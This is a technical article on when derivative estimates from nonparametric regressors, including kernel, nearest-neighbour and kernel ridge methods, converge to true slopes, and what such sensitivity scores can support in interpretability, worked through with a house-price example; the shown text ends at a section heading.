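# Input gradients as measures of sensitivity: when derivative estimates from nonparametric regressors are consistent, and what they can support in interpretability

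## Input gradients and what it means to estimate them consistently

An input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of a function with respect to its inputs, evaluated at a particular point. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. Statisticians compute input gradients for functions fitted to data, and interpretability researchers compute them for neural networks, where the inputs may be the pixels of an image. Both groups tend to read a large entry as a sign that the input matters, but "matters" can mean several things, and a fitted function can predict very well even when its derivatives are badly wrong.

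### Terms, with house prices as the example

Suppose an estate agent has records of $n$ house sales, each with a price $Y$ and inputs $X$ (floor area, age and distance from the town centre). The regression function $f(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average price over all houses whose inputs equal $x$. It has the smallest mean squared error of any function that predicts price from these inputs, so Ausset, Clémençon and Portier (2020) estimate its gradient in *Nearest Neighbour Based Estimates of Gradients*. The agent cannot observe $f$ directly, so she fits a function $\hat f$, called the regressor, to the $n$ noisy sale prices.

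If the agent assumes that price changes by a fixed amount with each square metre and each year of age, the slope for floor area is a single number that textbook methods can estimate. Nonparametric regression requires much weaker assumptions, typically only that $f$ is smooth, so the slope can differ from house to house. An extra square metre may add a lot to the price of a small flat and little to that of a villa.

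A sensitivity score reduces these slopes to one number per input, usually the average absolute slope or the average squared slope over the data. Taking the absolute value or the square keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of an output $z^2$, where $z$ follows a standard normal distribution. The slope $2z$ averages to zero, even though $z$ determines the output completely. Scores also depend on units (a slope per square metre is about eleven times a slope per square foot), so comparing inputs requires a common scale.

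Ausset and colleagues used estimated average absolute slopes to decide which inputs a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, should try to split on. Prediction loss fell on all five of their datasets, by about 2 percent on a set of 53,940 diamond prices. This is decent evidence that estimated slopes can guide a search, but little evidence about whether any particular slope was right, because even a crude ranking of the inputs can help a search.

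A regressor is consistent if $\hat f(x)$ converges to $f(x)$ as the number of sales grows. It is derivative-consistent if the slopes of $\hat f$ also converge to the slopes of $f$.

### Three claims that a gradient may have to support

With invented figures, the agent might say any of the following about one house:

- The model adds €2,400 to its prediction per extra square metre.
- Among houses of this age and location, the average price rises by €2,000 per extra square metre.
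- Building an extra square metre onto this house would raise its price by €1,200.

All of these can be true at once. The €2,400 is a fact about $\hat f$, and a computer can obtain it without statistical error. A program that evaluates $\hat f$ is a chain of elementary operations with known derivatives, which automatic differentiation combines by the chain rule. The result is exact up to rounding wherever $\hat f$ has a derivative, even if the model predicts prices badly. But it describes only the response to a very small change, and the slope may not hold over a thirty-metre extension.

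The €2,000 is a fact about $f$, so the agent has to estimate it, and the €2,400 is one estimate. Here the agent needs the derivative estimates to be consistent and has to know how fast they converge.

The €1,200 is the effect of an intervention. In this example larger houses also tend to have better kitchens, which nobody recorded, so the slope of $f$ mixes the value of the space with the value of the kitchens. Data on more sales would make the estimate of the €2,000 more precise but would not help the agent find the €1,200. For that the agent needs a causal assumption, for instance that no unrecorded factor influences both floor area and price. Where such factors exist, analysts need something else, such as an instrument, a variable that shifts the input and affects the outcome only through it. *Estimating individual treatment effects under unobserved confounding using binary instruments*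 (2022) studies this setting, and its analysis assumes rates of convergence for its estimates in addition to its causal assumptions.

### Accurate values with wild slopes

It would be convenient if good predictions guaranteed good slopes. They don't, and one line of algebra is enough to see it. Take a single input $x$ and suppose that the regressor fitted to $n$ observations is

$$\hat f(x) = f(x) + \frac{\sin(n^2 x)}{n}.$$

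The sine never exceeds 1 in size, so the error in the values is at most $1/n$ everywhere and vanishes as $n$ grows. No one could ask for much better from a consistent regressor. Differentiating gives

$$\hat f'(x) = f'(x) + n\cos(n^2 x),$$

and the error in the slope reaches $n$. At $n = 100$ the predictions are within 0.01 of the truth and the slopes are off by as much as 100. At $n = 1{,}000$ the predictions are ten times better and the slopes ten times worse. On a plot the two curves would look identical, because the ripple is too shallow and too fine to see.

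Averaging does not fix the usual scores. The average absolute slope error is about $0.64n$ over any fixed interval, so a score built from absolute slopes grows without limit as the predictions improve, and one built from squared slopes grows even faster. The signed average slope does converge to the true value. Its error over an interval from $u$ to $v$ is the difference between the value errors at the two ends, divided by $v-u$, which is at most $2/(n(v-u))$. However, the signed average is also the summary that gave zero for $z^2$.

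The sine-wave example is artificial, but the same failure occurs in nearest-neighbour regression. This method predicts the price of a house as the average price of the $m$ most similar houses in the records. According to *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates* (Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues, 1994), the statistician Charles Stone showed in 1977 that the method is consistent for every distribution in which $Y$ has a finite mean absolute value, provided that $m$ grows while $m/n$ shrinks to zero. But the fitted function is made of flat pieces, so its slope is zero wherever the slope is defined, whatever the data.

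### Curvature as the repair

The sine example works because its error bends very sharply. Let $g = \hat f - f$ be the error as a function of $x$, $\varepsilon$ the largest value of $|g|$, and $B$ the largest value of $|g''|$, where the second derivative $g''$ measures how sharply the error bends. In the example, $\varepsilon = 1/n$ but $B = n^3$.

If $B$ is under control, the slope of the error cannot be large for long without carrying $g$ outside its bounds. To make this precise, take a point $x$ and step a distance $h$ to each side. Taylor's theorem gives $g(x+h) = g(x) + h g'(x)$ and $g(x-h) = g(x) - h g'(x)$, each up to a remainder of at most $Bh^2/2$. Subtract the second equation from the first. The left side is at most $2\varepsilon$ in size, the remainders add at most $Bh^2$, and dividing by $2h$ leaves

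$$|g'(x)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{h} + \frac{Bh}{2}.$$

This holds for every $h$, so we may choose the best one, $h = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/B}$, and obtain $|g'(x)| \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon B}$. In the usual notation,

$$\sup|g'|^2 \le 2\,\sup|g|\,\sup|g''|.$$

Hadamard published this inequality in 1914, according to MathWorld's *Landau-Kolmogorov Constants*, and the constant 2 is the best possible on the whole real line. *Autour d'un problème extrémal étudié par Edmund Landau* (Balazard, 2020) explains it with a particle that has limited acceleration and must stay inside a narrow corridor. The particle cannot go fast, because it would not have room to brake before the wall.

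So if the regressor's values converge and the curvature of the error is bounded by a fixed $B$, the slopes converge too. The curvature may even grow, as long as the product $\varepsilon B$ goes to zero. In the sine example that product is $n^2$, so the condition fails. For fixed $B$, the bound on the slope error shrinks only as the square root of the value error. With $B = 2$, a value error of 0.01 guarantees a slope error of at most 0.2, and cutting the value error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, lowers that bound only tenfold, to 0.02.

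There are two catches. First, $g$ involves both functions, so bounding its curvature requires an assumption about the unknown $f$ as well as a restriction on $\hat f$. The analyst can enforce the restriction, for example by penalising rough fits, but largely has to assume that $f$ is smooth. Second, real data cover a bounded range. Near the ends of an interval there is no room to step to both sides, and Balazard's formulas show the worst case rising from $\sqrt{2\varepsilon B}$ to $2\sqrt{\varepsilon B}$ there (on any interval longer than $2\sqrt{\varepsilon/B}$), because the particle may be at top speed when observation begins. The affected strip at each end has width $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/B}$, so for fixed $B$ it shrinks as the estimated values become more accurate, but slopes for the largest and smallest houses in the records should be trusted less than slopes for ordinary ones.

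### How fast slopes can converge

The curvature inequality turns a given value error into a bound on the slope error. It doesn't say how small either error can be with $n$ observations. Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, answered that question. The best achievable error for a derivative of $f$ at a point shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-(a-k)/(2a+d)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $d$ the number of inputs. The order of the derivative is $k$: 0 for the value itself, 1 for a slope. The smoothness of $f$ is $a$, which must exceed $k$. For a whole number $a$ it means, roughly, that $f$ has $a$ bounded derivatives. A common exact definition, which *Estimation of a function of low local dimensionality by deep neural networks* (2019) states in full, splits $a$ into a whole number $q$ plus a remainder $s$ between 0 (excluded) and 1. All partial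 derivatives of order $q$ must exist, and between any two points $x$ and $z$ they may differ by at most $C\|x-z\|^s$ for some constant $C$. With $a = 2$ this requires that the slopes of $f$ change no faster than in proportion to distance, which is a curvature bound of the kind used above. (That paper gives the exponent for values as $2a/(2a+d)$, twice Stone's, because it measures squared error.)

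The rate is minimax, meaning that it is the best worst-case rate any method can achieve over the class. A particular $f$ may be easier to estimate. If house prices were exactly linear, a straight-line fit would do far better, but the agent has no guarantee that they are.

A simple method attains the rate and shows where the exponent comes from. Let $a = 2$. To estimate the slope at one house, take all sales within a distance $h$ of it in input space, fit a plane to them by least squares, and use the plane's tilt as the estimate. Within this ball the true function departs from a plane by about $h^2$, which can cause an error of about $h^2$ in the plane's height and about $h^2/h = h$ in its tilt. The ball holds about $nh^d$ sales, so noise adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$ to the height and $1/h$ times as much to the tilt. A wider ball reduces the error from noise but increases the error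 from misfit. For both the height and the tilt, the two errors are equal when $h = n^{-1/(4+d)}$. The value error is then about $h^2 = n^{-2/(4+d)}$ and the slope error about $h = n^{-1/(4+d)}$. Ausset and colleagues reach the same slope exponent, up to logarithmic factors, by fitting planes to nearest neighbours, with about $n^{4/(4+d)}$ neighbours per fit.

No method can improve on this rate. Stone's proof uses a version of the sine example in which the altered function stays smooth enough to belong to the class. It takes any candidate $f$ and adds a small wiggle of width $h$ and height about $h^a$, placed so that its slope is not zero at the point of interest. About $nh^d$ observations fall on the wiggle, and each carries a squared signal of about $h^{2a}$, so the total evidence for the wiggle is about $nh^{2a+d}$. When $h = n^{-1/(2a+d)}$, this total stays constant as $n$ grows, so no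 test can reliably detect the wiggle. But the two functions differ in slope by about $h^{a-1}$, so any estimator must err by at least half that amount on one of them with a probability that does not vanish.

With $a = 2$ the consequences look like this:

| Inputs $d$ | Exponent for values | Exponent for slopes | Data needed to halve value error | Data needed to halve slope error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
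| 1 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 10 | 1/7 | 1/14 | 128 times | 16,384 times |
| 100 | 1/52 | 1/104 | about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times | about 2 × 10³¹ times |

The multipliers follow from the exponents. If the error shrinks as $n^{-1/14}$, halving it takes $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ times the data, so an agent with ten inputs and 1,000 sales would need about 16 million sales to halve the worst-case error in a slope. This growth in the data needed as inputs are added is called the curse of dimensionality. It happens because the ball around a house must hold enough sales to average out the noise, and in ten dimensions a small ball holds almost none.

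Sensitivity scores average over many points, but averaging the error over a region does not improve the rate at which one can estimate the whole slope function. *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1982) gives the same exponent for the average error over a region as for the error at a single point, and a rate slower by a logarithmic factor for the largest error. These rates do not settle how well one can estimate a score, because a single averaged number is easier to estimate than a whole function.

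The theorem also requires the density of the inputs to be bounded away from zero near the point in question, and Stone thought the rate was probably unachievable where the density falls to zero. Data that do not fill the input space, such as images, violate this condition.

Only further assumptions about $f$, such as more smoothness, can improve on the figures in the table. With $a = 10$ and $d = 10$, the slope exponent is $9/30$, so halving the slope error takes only about ten times the data. But the local fit that attains this rate uses polynomials of degree 9 in ten inputs, which have 92,378 coefficients, so the method needs at least that many sales in the ball around each house to work at all. I don't expect anyone to see that rate in practice.

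Assumptions about structure are more promising. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) lists several kinds of structure that improve the rate to that of a low-dimensional problem. In an additive model, the price is a sum of separate curves for area, age and distance. In a single-index model, it depends on one weighted sum of the inputs. Sparsity of the gradient, where only a few inputs have any local effect, helps less than one might expect, at least in the bound that Ausset and colleagues prove. That bound has the square root of the number of active inputs as a factor, and its exponent still contains the full dimension.

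## Finite differences of a kernel regressor

In its simplest form, kernel regression predicts the price of a house by averaging the recorded prices of houses whose features lie within a distance $h$, the bandwidth, of its own. Like nearest-neighbour regression, it produces a function with flat pieces and jumps, so the exact derivative is useless, but a difference over a longer step can still estimate the slope. For example, we can predict the prices of two houses, one 10 m² larger than the house at hand and one 10 m² smaller. The two predictions average partly different sales, and their difference divided by 20 estimates the price of an additional square metre.

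In *Gradient Weights help Nonparametric Regressors*, Kpotufe and Boularias (2012) built a sensitivity score from such differences and proved it consistent. The full version, *Gradients Weights improve Regression and Classification* (Kpotufe, Boularias and colleagues, 2016), has the same theorem, a longer analysis of why the scores help prediction, and many more experiments.

### The score

Let $K$ be a weight that depends on distance and vanishes beyond the bandwidth. The regressor is

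$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_j K(\|x-X_j\|/h)\,Y_j}{\sum_j K(\|x-X_j\|/h)}.$$

A box kernel, which gives every sale in the ball the same weight, makes this a plain average. Write $e_i$ for a unit step along input $i$, $t$ for the length of the step, and $f_i'$ for the partial derivative of $f$ along input $i$. The score for input $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \frac{|\hat f(X_j+te_i)-\hat f(X_j-te_i)|}{2t}\;\mathbf 1\{X_j\text{ kept}\},$$

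and its estimand is $E|f_i'(X)|$, the average absolute slope. Computing it takes two predictions per input at each data point. The same differences can also fill a matrix, as in *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct* (2020).

The indicator drops points with too few neighbours. It keeps a house only if there are at least $2d\ln(2n)+\ln(4/\delta)$ recorded sales within $h/2$ of each of the house's two shifted versions, where $\delta$ is a failure probability that the analyst chooses. With three inputs, 1,000 sales and $\delta = 0.05$, the minimum is 50 sales. A dropped house contributes zero to the sum but still counts in $n$, so dropping houses lowers the score.

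Noise pushes the score up. Even if floor area had no effect on price, the two predictions would differ by chance, and because of the absolute value these differences would not cancel across houses. Suppose sale prices are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of €30,000, each ball holds 100 sales, the balls do not overlap, and $t$ is 10 m². The score is then about €170 per square metre, although the true value is zero. A positive score alone is therefore no evidence that an input matters.

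### The error bound

Theorem 11 of the 2016 paper bounds the error of all $d$ scores at once. For $n$ large enough, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every input $i$ satisfies

$$\bigl|S_i-E|f_i'(X)|\bigr| \le \frac1t\left(\sqrt{\frac{A_n}{nh^d}}+h\sum_{j=1}^d M_j\right)+2M_i\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d/\delta)}{n}}+\mu(\partial_{t,i})\right)+\varepsilon_{t,i}.$$

Here $M_j$ is the largest absolute slope of $f$ along input $j$, and $A_n$ combines the noise variance, the number of inputs and some slowly growing factors.

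The first bracket contains the errors in the predicted values. The noise in an average over a ball of radius $h$ is again about $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$. The average also includes houses that differ from the one at the centre, which shifts it by at most $h\sum_j M_j$ (the smoothing bias). The finite difference divides both errors by $t$. If each of the agent's two predictions is off by up to €5,000, the slope error is up to €500 per square metre with her 10 m² step and up to €5,000 per square metre with a 1 m² step.

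The second bracket contains a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is rarely a problem, and the boundary mass $\mu(\partial_{t,i})$. The boundary mass is the probability that a step of length $t$ along input $i$, in at least one direction, moves a randomly chosen house outside the support. For such houses, the score may have too few neighbours to use.

The last term, $\varepsilon_{t,i}$, is the most that $f_i'$ can change within a distance $t$ along input $i$. A finite difference measures the average slope over the step, so it doesn't show how the slope varies within the step.

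### Where the proof uses its assumptions

The proof moves from the score to its estimand through a chain of replacements, each with its own error and its own assumptions.

| Replacement | Error | Assumptions used |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat f$ by the same local average of noise-free values | $\sqrt{A_n/(nh^d)}$, divided by $t$ | Noise with mean zero, bounded variance and controlled tails; balls of radius $h$ have probability at least of order $h^d$ |
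| The noise-free local average by $f$ | $h\sum_j M_j$, divided by $t$ | Bounded derivatives up to $t+h$ outside the support |
| The finite difference of $f$ by $f_i'$ | $\varepsilon_{t,i}$ | $f_i'$ uniformly continuous, also slightly outside the support |
| Kept points by all points | $M_i$ times a sampling error plus the boundary mass | The same lower bound on probability; $h$ at least $(\log^2(n/\delta)/n)^{1/d}$ |
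| The sample average of $\lvert f_i'\rvert$ by its expectation | $M_i\sqrt{\ln(2d/\delta)/n}$ | Independent observations; bounded $f_i'$ |

The noise step is the hardest because the score evaluates $\hat f$ at the same houses used to fit it, and a standard noise bound applies only to a single fixed point. Kpotufe and colleagues instead bound the noise for all possible groups of neighbours at once. Balls can pick out at most $(2n)^{d+2}$ different groups from the sample, so this bound is larger than the fixed-point bound by a factor of only about $\sqrt{d\log n}$.

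That argument works with bounded noise, so the proof first sets aside an unlikely event in which some observation has an extreme error. The cut-off for "extreme" enters $A_n$. If large errors are exponentially rare, the cut-off grows only like $\log n$. The paper's formal noise condition is much weaker than that, and if the noise had a finite variance and nothing more, the cut-off could grow like $\sqrt n$ and the noise term would never shrink. The consistency result therefore needs thin tails in practice. (The theorem's $A_n$ also contains a division by $\log^2(n/\delta)$ that is missing from the lemma behind it. The discrepancy affects logarithmic factors only.)

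The shifted house $X_j + te_i$ may be larger than any house in the market. Because $f$ is an average over houses that exist, it is undefined there. The proof therefore assumes that $f$ extends smoothly to a margin of width $\tau$ around the support and that $t+h\le\tau$.

The support must also be bounded (the paper rescales its diameter to 1) and full-dimensional, with a continuous density. A density bounded away from zero then gives the lower bound on the probability of a ball. The support would not be full-dimensional if, for example, the number of rooms rose in exact proportion to floor area. The records would lie on a line, and a step in floor area alone would move every house off it. The boundary mass would equal 1 however small the step, so the error bound would never go to zero. Kpotufe and colleagues list this case as an open question.

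For a full-dimensional support the theorem gives consistency when

$$t\to0,\qquad h\to0,\qquad h/t\to0,\qquad \frac{n}{\log n}\,h^d\,t^2\to\infty.$$

A shrinking $t$ removes the boundary mass and the blurring, $h/t\to0$ removes the smoothing bias, and the last condition removes the noise. The paper's example is $t$ proportional to $\sqrt h$ with $h$ proportional to $1/\log n$. This choice is consistent, but the bound shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so halving it means raising $n$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand observations to a trillion.

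### The rate that the bound gives

A better choice of $h$ helps a good deal. Suppose that $f_i'$ is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to distance, and that the boundary mass is of order $t$, as it is for a box. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{t\sqrt{nh^d}}+\frac ht+t.$$

With $t=\sqrt h$, the second and third terms both equal $\sqrt h$, and the noise term is $n^{-1/2}h^{-(d+1)/2}$. Setting the noise equal to $\sqrt h$ gives $h^{d+2}=1/n$, so

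$$h=n^{-1/(d+2)},\qquad \text{error}\approx n^{-1/(2(d+2))}.$$

At this bandwidth, the error in the values is about $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and the error in the score is the square root of that, as in the curvature inequality.

| Inputs $d$ | Exponent | Data needed to halve the bound | $n^{-1/(2(d+2))}$ at $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 64 times | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1/14 | 16,384 times | 0.61 |
| 21 | 1/46 | about 7 × 10¹³ times | 0.86 |

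I chose no constants, so the last column shows only how far the bound has fallen from its starting value. With 21 inputs and 1,000 observations, it has barely fallen. In that case, the formulas give $h\approx0.74$ and $t\approx0.86$ on a support of diameter 1, so almost every step leaves the support and the bound is uninformative.

These figures describe an upper bound, so the score may converge faster, and other methods may do better. When the slopes are Lipschitz, Stone's minimax exponent for individual slopes is $1/(d+4)$, or 1/5, 1/9 and 1/25 for the same three cases. An average slope should be no harder to estimate.

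### Steps as short as the bandwidth

In most of their experiments, Kpotufe and colleagues set $t=h/2$. The theorem does not support this choice, because $h/t$ then stays at 2 however large the sample is, and the smoothing-bias term equals $2\sum_j M_j$, which is larger than any of the slopes that the scores estimate.

The rule may still be sound, because the theorem's bound on smoothing bias is very pessimistic and allows for the two predictions to err by the maximum amount in opposite directions. Suppose there is one input with a uniform density, and $f$ is a straight line of slope $s$. Away from the edges, the houses to the left and right of the centre balance out, so the local average equals $f$ exactly, leaving aside noise and the random spacing of the data. The score then recovers $|s|$ for any $t$.

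Something similar happens for curved $f$. If both the density and the slopes of $f$ are Lipschitz, the first-order errors cancel in the interior and the smoothing bias in the values falls from order $h$ to order $h^2$. Putting $h^2$ in place of $h$ in the calculation above gives

$$\frac{1}{t\sqrt{nh^d}}+\frac{h^2}{t}+t.$$

The best step is now proportional to $h$, and with $h=n^{-1/(d+4)}$ the error is of order $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, which matches Stone's exponent. This calculation is heuristic, but it suggests that the requirement $h/t\to0$ comes from the method of proof.

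The cancellation fails near the edges. At the smallest house in the straight-line example, with $t=h/2$ and a box kernel, the upper ball covers houses from 0 to $1.5h$ above the minimum and the lower ball covers only those from 0 to $0.5h$. Their averages are $0.5h$ apart although the step spans $h$, so the estimate is half the true slope. The theoretical dropping rule would discard this point, but the rule used in the experiments would keep it, because that rule discarded a point only when one of the two balls contained no data. The theoretical rule would have been unusable in the experiments because, with 21 inputs, 1,000 observations and $\delta=0.05$, it requires 324 neighbours around each shifted point. Edge points make up a share of order $h$ of the data, so their effect on the average fades as $h$ shrinks.

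### Fitting planes to nearest neighbours

The smoothing bias arises because an average ignores the tilt of $f$ within the ball. A local plane absorbs the tilt, which is the approach of Ausset and colleagues. At a given house $x$, they take the $k$ nearest sales and choose an intercept $a$ and a slope vector $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,k\text{ nearest}}\bigl(Y_j-a-b\cdot(X_j-x)\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^d|b_i|.$$

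The vector $b$ estimates the gradient at $x$, including the sign of each component. The penalty, known as the lasso, sets small slopes to exactly zero when $\lambda$ is large enough. This addresses a problem with finite differences, which always give a positive score even to inputs that have no effect.

Let $r$ be an upper bound on the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, which holds with high probability, and let $s_x$ be the number of inputs with a non-zero slope at $x$. For suitable $k$ and $\lambda$, the error of the gradient estimate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

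$$576\sqrt{s_x}\left(\frac1r\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\log(16d/\delta)}{k}}+Lr\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise, and $L$ measures how fast $f$ departs from its tangent plane at $x$. The noise is again divided by a length, but the bound has no term corresponding to $h/t$. The radius $r$ replaces both $h$ and $t$, and the only remaining bias is the curvature term $Lr$. The proven exponent is therefore $1/(d+4)$, compared with $1/(2(d+2))$ in the finite-difference theorem.

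The assumptions about the density and $f$ also apply only near $x$. Within some fixed distance of $x$, the density must stay between two positive bounds that differ by at most a factor of 2, and it must be Lipschitz at $x$. Over the same region, $f$ must differ from its tangent plane at $x$ by at most $L$ times the squared distance from $x$. The noise must be independent of the inputs and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. A house at the edge of the support fails the density condition, so the theorem excludes the same houses that cause trouble for finite differences.

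The theorem is useful for showing how the error scales, but its bound is too loose to use as an error bar. With one active input and $L=1$, the curvature term alone exceeds 1 unless $r$ is below 1/576. If the data are uniform on a cube with three inputs, a radius that small requires about 48 million observations for each neighbour in the fit.

There is also a practical problem, because the recommended $\lambda$ depends on $\sigma$ and $L$, which the analyst does not know. Ausset and colleagues choose $k$ and $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation on prediction error, which they call a proxy because the data contain prices and no slopes. Kpotufe and colleagues also use cross-validation on predictions to choose $h$. Choosing parameters this way favors accurate predicted values, which do not guarantee accurate slopes.

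One remedy is to smooth more than one would for prediction alone. Manage, Wang and Wells (2026), in *Nonparametric Regression via Tree-Guided Feature Aggregation*, tune one bandwidth per input for prediction, then widen the bandwidths by raising each inverse squared bandwidth to the power 3/4 before fitting local planes. To avoid the boundary, they summarise the slopes using only the tenth of the sample with the most neighbours. The exponent 3/4 worked well in their simulations, but the best amount of extra smoothing depends on how many inputs matter, which the analyst usually wants to find out.

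### Reweighting the inputs

Kpotufe and Boularias developed their scores to improve prediction. After computing them, they refit the regressor with the distance

$$\rho(x,z)=\sqrt{\sum_i W_i(x_i-z_i)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the score of input $i$ or, in the 2016 version, also its square. If price hardly varies with age, age now counts for little in the distance, and the ball around a house stretches to take in older and newer houses of similar size and location. The average covers more sales, which reduces noise, and the extra sales add little bias because their prices are similar.

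The 2016 analysis bounds the bias using the most that $f$ can differ between two houses at a distance $\rho$, which is $\rho\sum_i M_i/\sqrt{W_i}$, where the sum runs over the inputs that affect $f$. Inputs with large slopes should therefore get large weights. Kpotufe and colleagues expect weighting to help only at intermediate sample sizes. With very little data every method fits noise, and with a lot of data the unweighted regressor also does well, since a fixed reweighting cannot change the exponent in the worst-case convergence rate.

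In their main comparison, they divided every input by its standard deviation and tested the method on ten regression problems. Four involve predicting the torque at a joint of a robot arm (Barrett or SARCOS). The errors below are for kernel regression with a box kernel and $t=h/2$, averaged over ten random runs. An error of 1 means the model does no better than always guessing the average output.

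| Dataset | Inputs | Training points | Unweighted | Score as weight | Squared score as weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett, joint 1 | 21 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Barrett, joint 5 | 21 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| SARCOS, joint 1 | 21 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| SARCOS, joint 5 | 21 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Boston housing | 13 | 300 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Concrete strength | 8 | 730 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
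| Wine quality | 11 | 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Telecom | 47 | 1,000 or 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Ailerons | 5 | 1,000 or 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Parkinson's | 21 | 1,000 or 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

For the last three datasets, the 2012 version lists 2,000 training points and the 2016 version lists 1,000, but the errors are identical for the two methods included in both versions. The plain score lowered the error on every problem but one of the ten. The exception was wine quality, where Kpotufe and Boularias found nearly uniform weights, so the new distance was almost the same as the old one.

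Nearest-neighbour regression showed the same pattern except on Telecom, where the error rose from 0.13 to 0.17 with the plain score and to 0.34 with its square. Kpotufe and colleagues attribute this to outliers and the untuned step $t$. When they chose $t$ by cross-validation in a separate set of runs, reweighting with the plain score helped on all ten problems, and the Telecom error fell from 0.086 to 0.069. These are good results for a preprocessing step that takes little computation.

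### Better predictions and correct scores

The experiments are much weaker evidence that the scores are correct. None of the ten problems has known slopes, so nobody could compare the scores with $E|f_i'(X)|$. Reweighting also doesn't require accurate scores. If every weight is wrong by up to a factor of 4, the constant $\sum_i M_i/\sqrt{W_i}$ changes by at most a factor of 2.

Kpotufe and colleagues also tried the third and fourth powers of the scores as weights. On joint 1 of the Barrett arm, the fourth power did best, with an error of 0.17 against 0.38 for the plain score. On joint 1 of the SARCOS arm, the square did best, and the fourth power raised the error to 0.37, more than double the unweighted figure. All the powers rank the inputs identically, but if one input has twice the score of another, the fourth power gives it sixteen times the weight. If predictive success identified the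 right measure of importance, that measure would differ between the two robot arms.

ReliefF, an older heuristic that weights inputs by comparing each data point with its neighbours, can also do well without estimating slopes directly. In a comparison on four classification problems, it reduced the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier by more than squared gradient scores did on forest cover types (0.023 against 0.011) and telescope data (0.015 against 0.005). On the other two problems, ReliefF slightly increased the average error and gradient scores slightly reduced it. Kpotufe and colleagues point out that the two sets of weights usually correlate, which probably explains why both work, since the weights only need to correlate roughly with the true slopes.

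The experiments also provide no evidence about interventions. The unrecorded kitchens make floor area more useful for finding comparable sales, so a score that includes the kitchens' value is a better weight for prediction, even though it would mislead an owner who plans an extension.

Simulations allow a direct check because the experimenter knows which inputs matter. Manage and colleagues generated outputs from five groups among 128 inputs, with noise at only 1 percent of the signal's standard deviation. Their method considers 255 candidates (single inputs and sums of related ones) and uses estimated slopes to decide how heavily to penalise each. In both nonlinear settings, it had the lowest median prediction error among the methods that did not know the true groups. With 5,000 observations and independent inputs, it also found 100 percent of the target variables in one setting and 98 percent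 in the other.

But only 13 percent of the variables it selected were true targets in the first setting, and only 4 percent in the second, although Manage and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the method selects exactly the right set as $n$ grows. The best predictor in a comparison can therefore still select mostly wrong variables. These percentages do not measure the accuracy of the slopes themselves, because the method also has a later selection step, which may have caused the errors.

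## Exact derivatives of kernel ridge regression

Kpotufe and colleagues needed a step length because a local average has no useful derivative. Kernel ridge regression fits a smooth function, so the estate agent can differentiate it exactly without choosing a step length. Whether this derivative approaches the slope of $f$ depends on the kernel, the penalty and the smoothness of $f$.

### The fit and its derivative

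A kernel $K(x,x')$ is now a function of two inputs that measures how similar they are. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2)$, for example, equals 1 for identical houses and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Every kernel defines a space $H$ of functions, built from weighted sums of bumps $K(\cdot,z)$. The space has a norm $\|f\|_H$, which is large for functions that wiggle a lot. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function in $H$ that minimises

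$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n (Y_j-f(X_j))^2+\lambda\|f\|_H^2.$$

The minimiser is always a sum of $n$ bumps, one at each data point:

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^n\alpha_jK(x,X_j),\qquad \alpha=(\mathbf K+n\lambda I)^{-1}Y,$$

where $\mathbf K$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between data points. The coefficients $\alpha_j$ do not depend on $x$, so to differentiate $\hat f$ we differentiate the kernel and keep the coefficients:

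$$\frac{\partial\hat f(x)}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{j=1}^n\alpha_j\frac{\partial K(x,X_j)}{\partial x_i}.$$

*On the Estimation of Derivatives Using Plug-in Kernel Ridge Regression Estimators* (Liu and Li, 2023) analyses this plug-in estimator. Higher derivatives work the same way if the kernel has them. The kernel $\exp(-|x-x'|)$ has no first derivative at $x=x'$, so its fits generally have a corner at every data point.

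Two data points are enough to see the method at work. Take $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the Gaussian kernel and $n\lambda=0.1$. The kernel value between the two points is $e^{-1/2}\approx0.607$, so the coefficients solve

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.607\\0.607&1.1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1\\\alpha_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives $\alpha_1\approx-0.720$ and $\alpha_2\approx1.306$. The derivative of the fit is

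$$\hat f'(x)=0.720\,x\,e^{-x^2/2}-1.306\,(x-1)\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2},$$

and at $x=0.5$ it is about 0.894. A straight line through the data has slope 1, and the penalty accounts for part of the difference. At $x=3$, far from both points, the same formula gives $-0.33$. Nothing in the data suggests a falling curve there. The fit falls because Gaussian bumps die away, so a slope outside the data reflects the choice of kernel.

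### From the norm to the slopes

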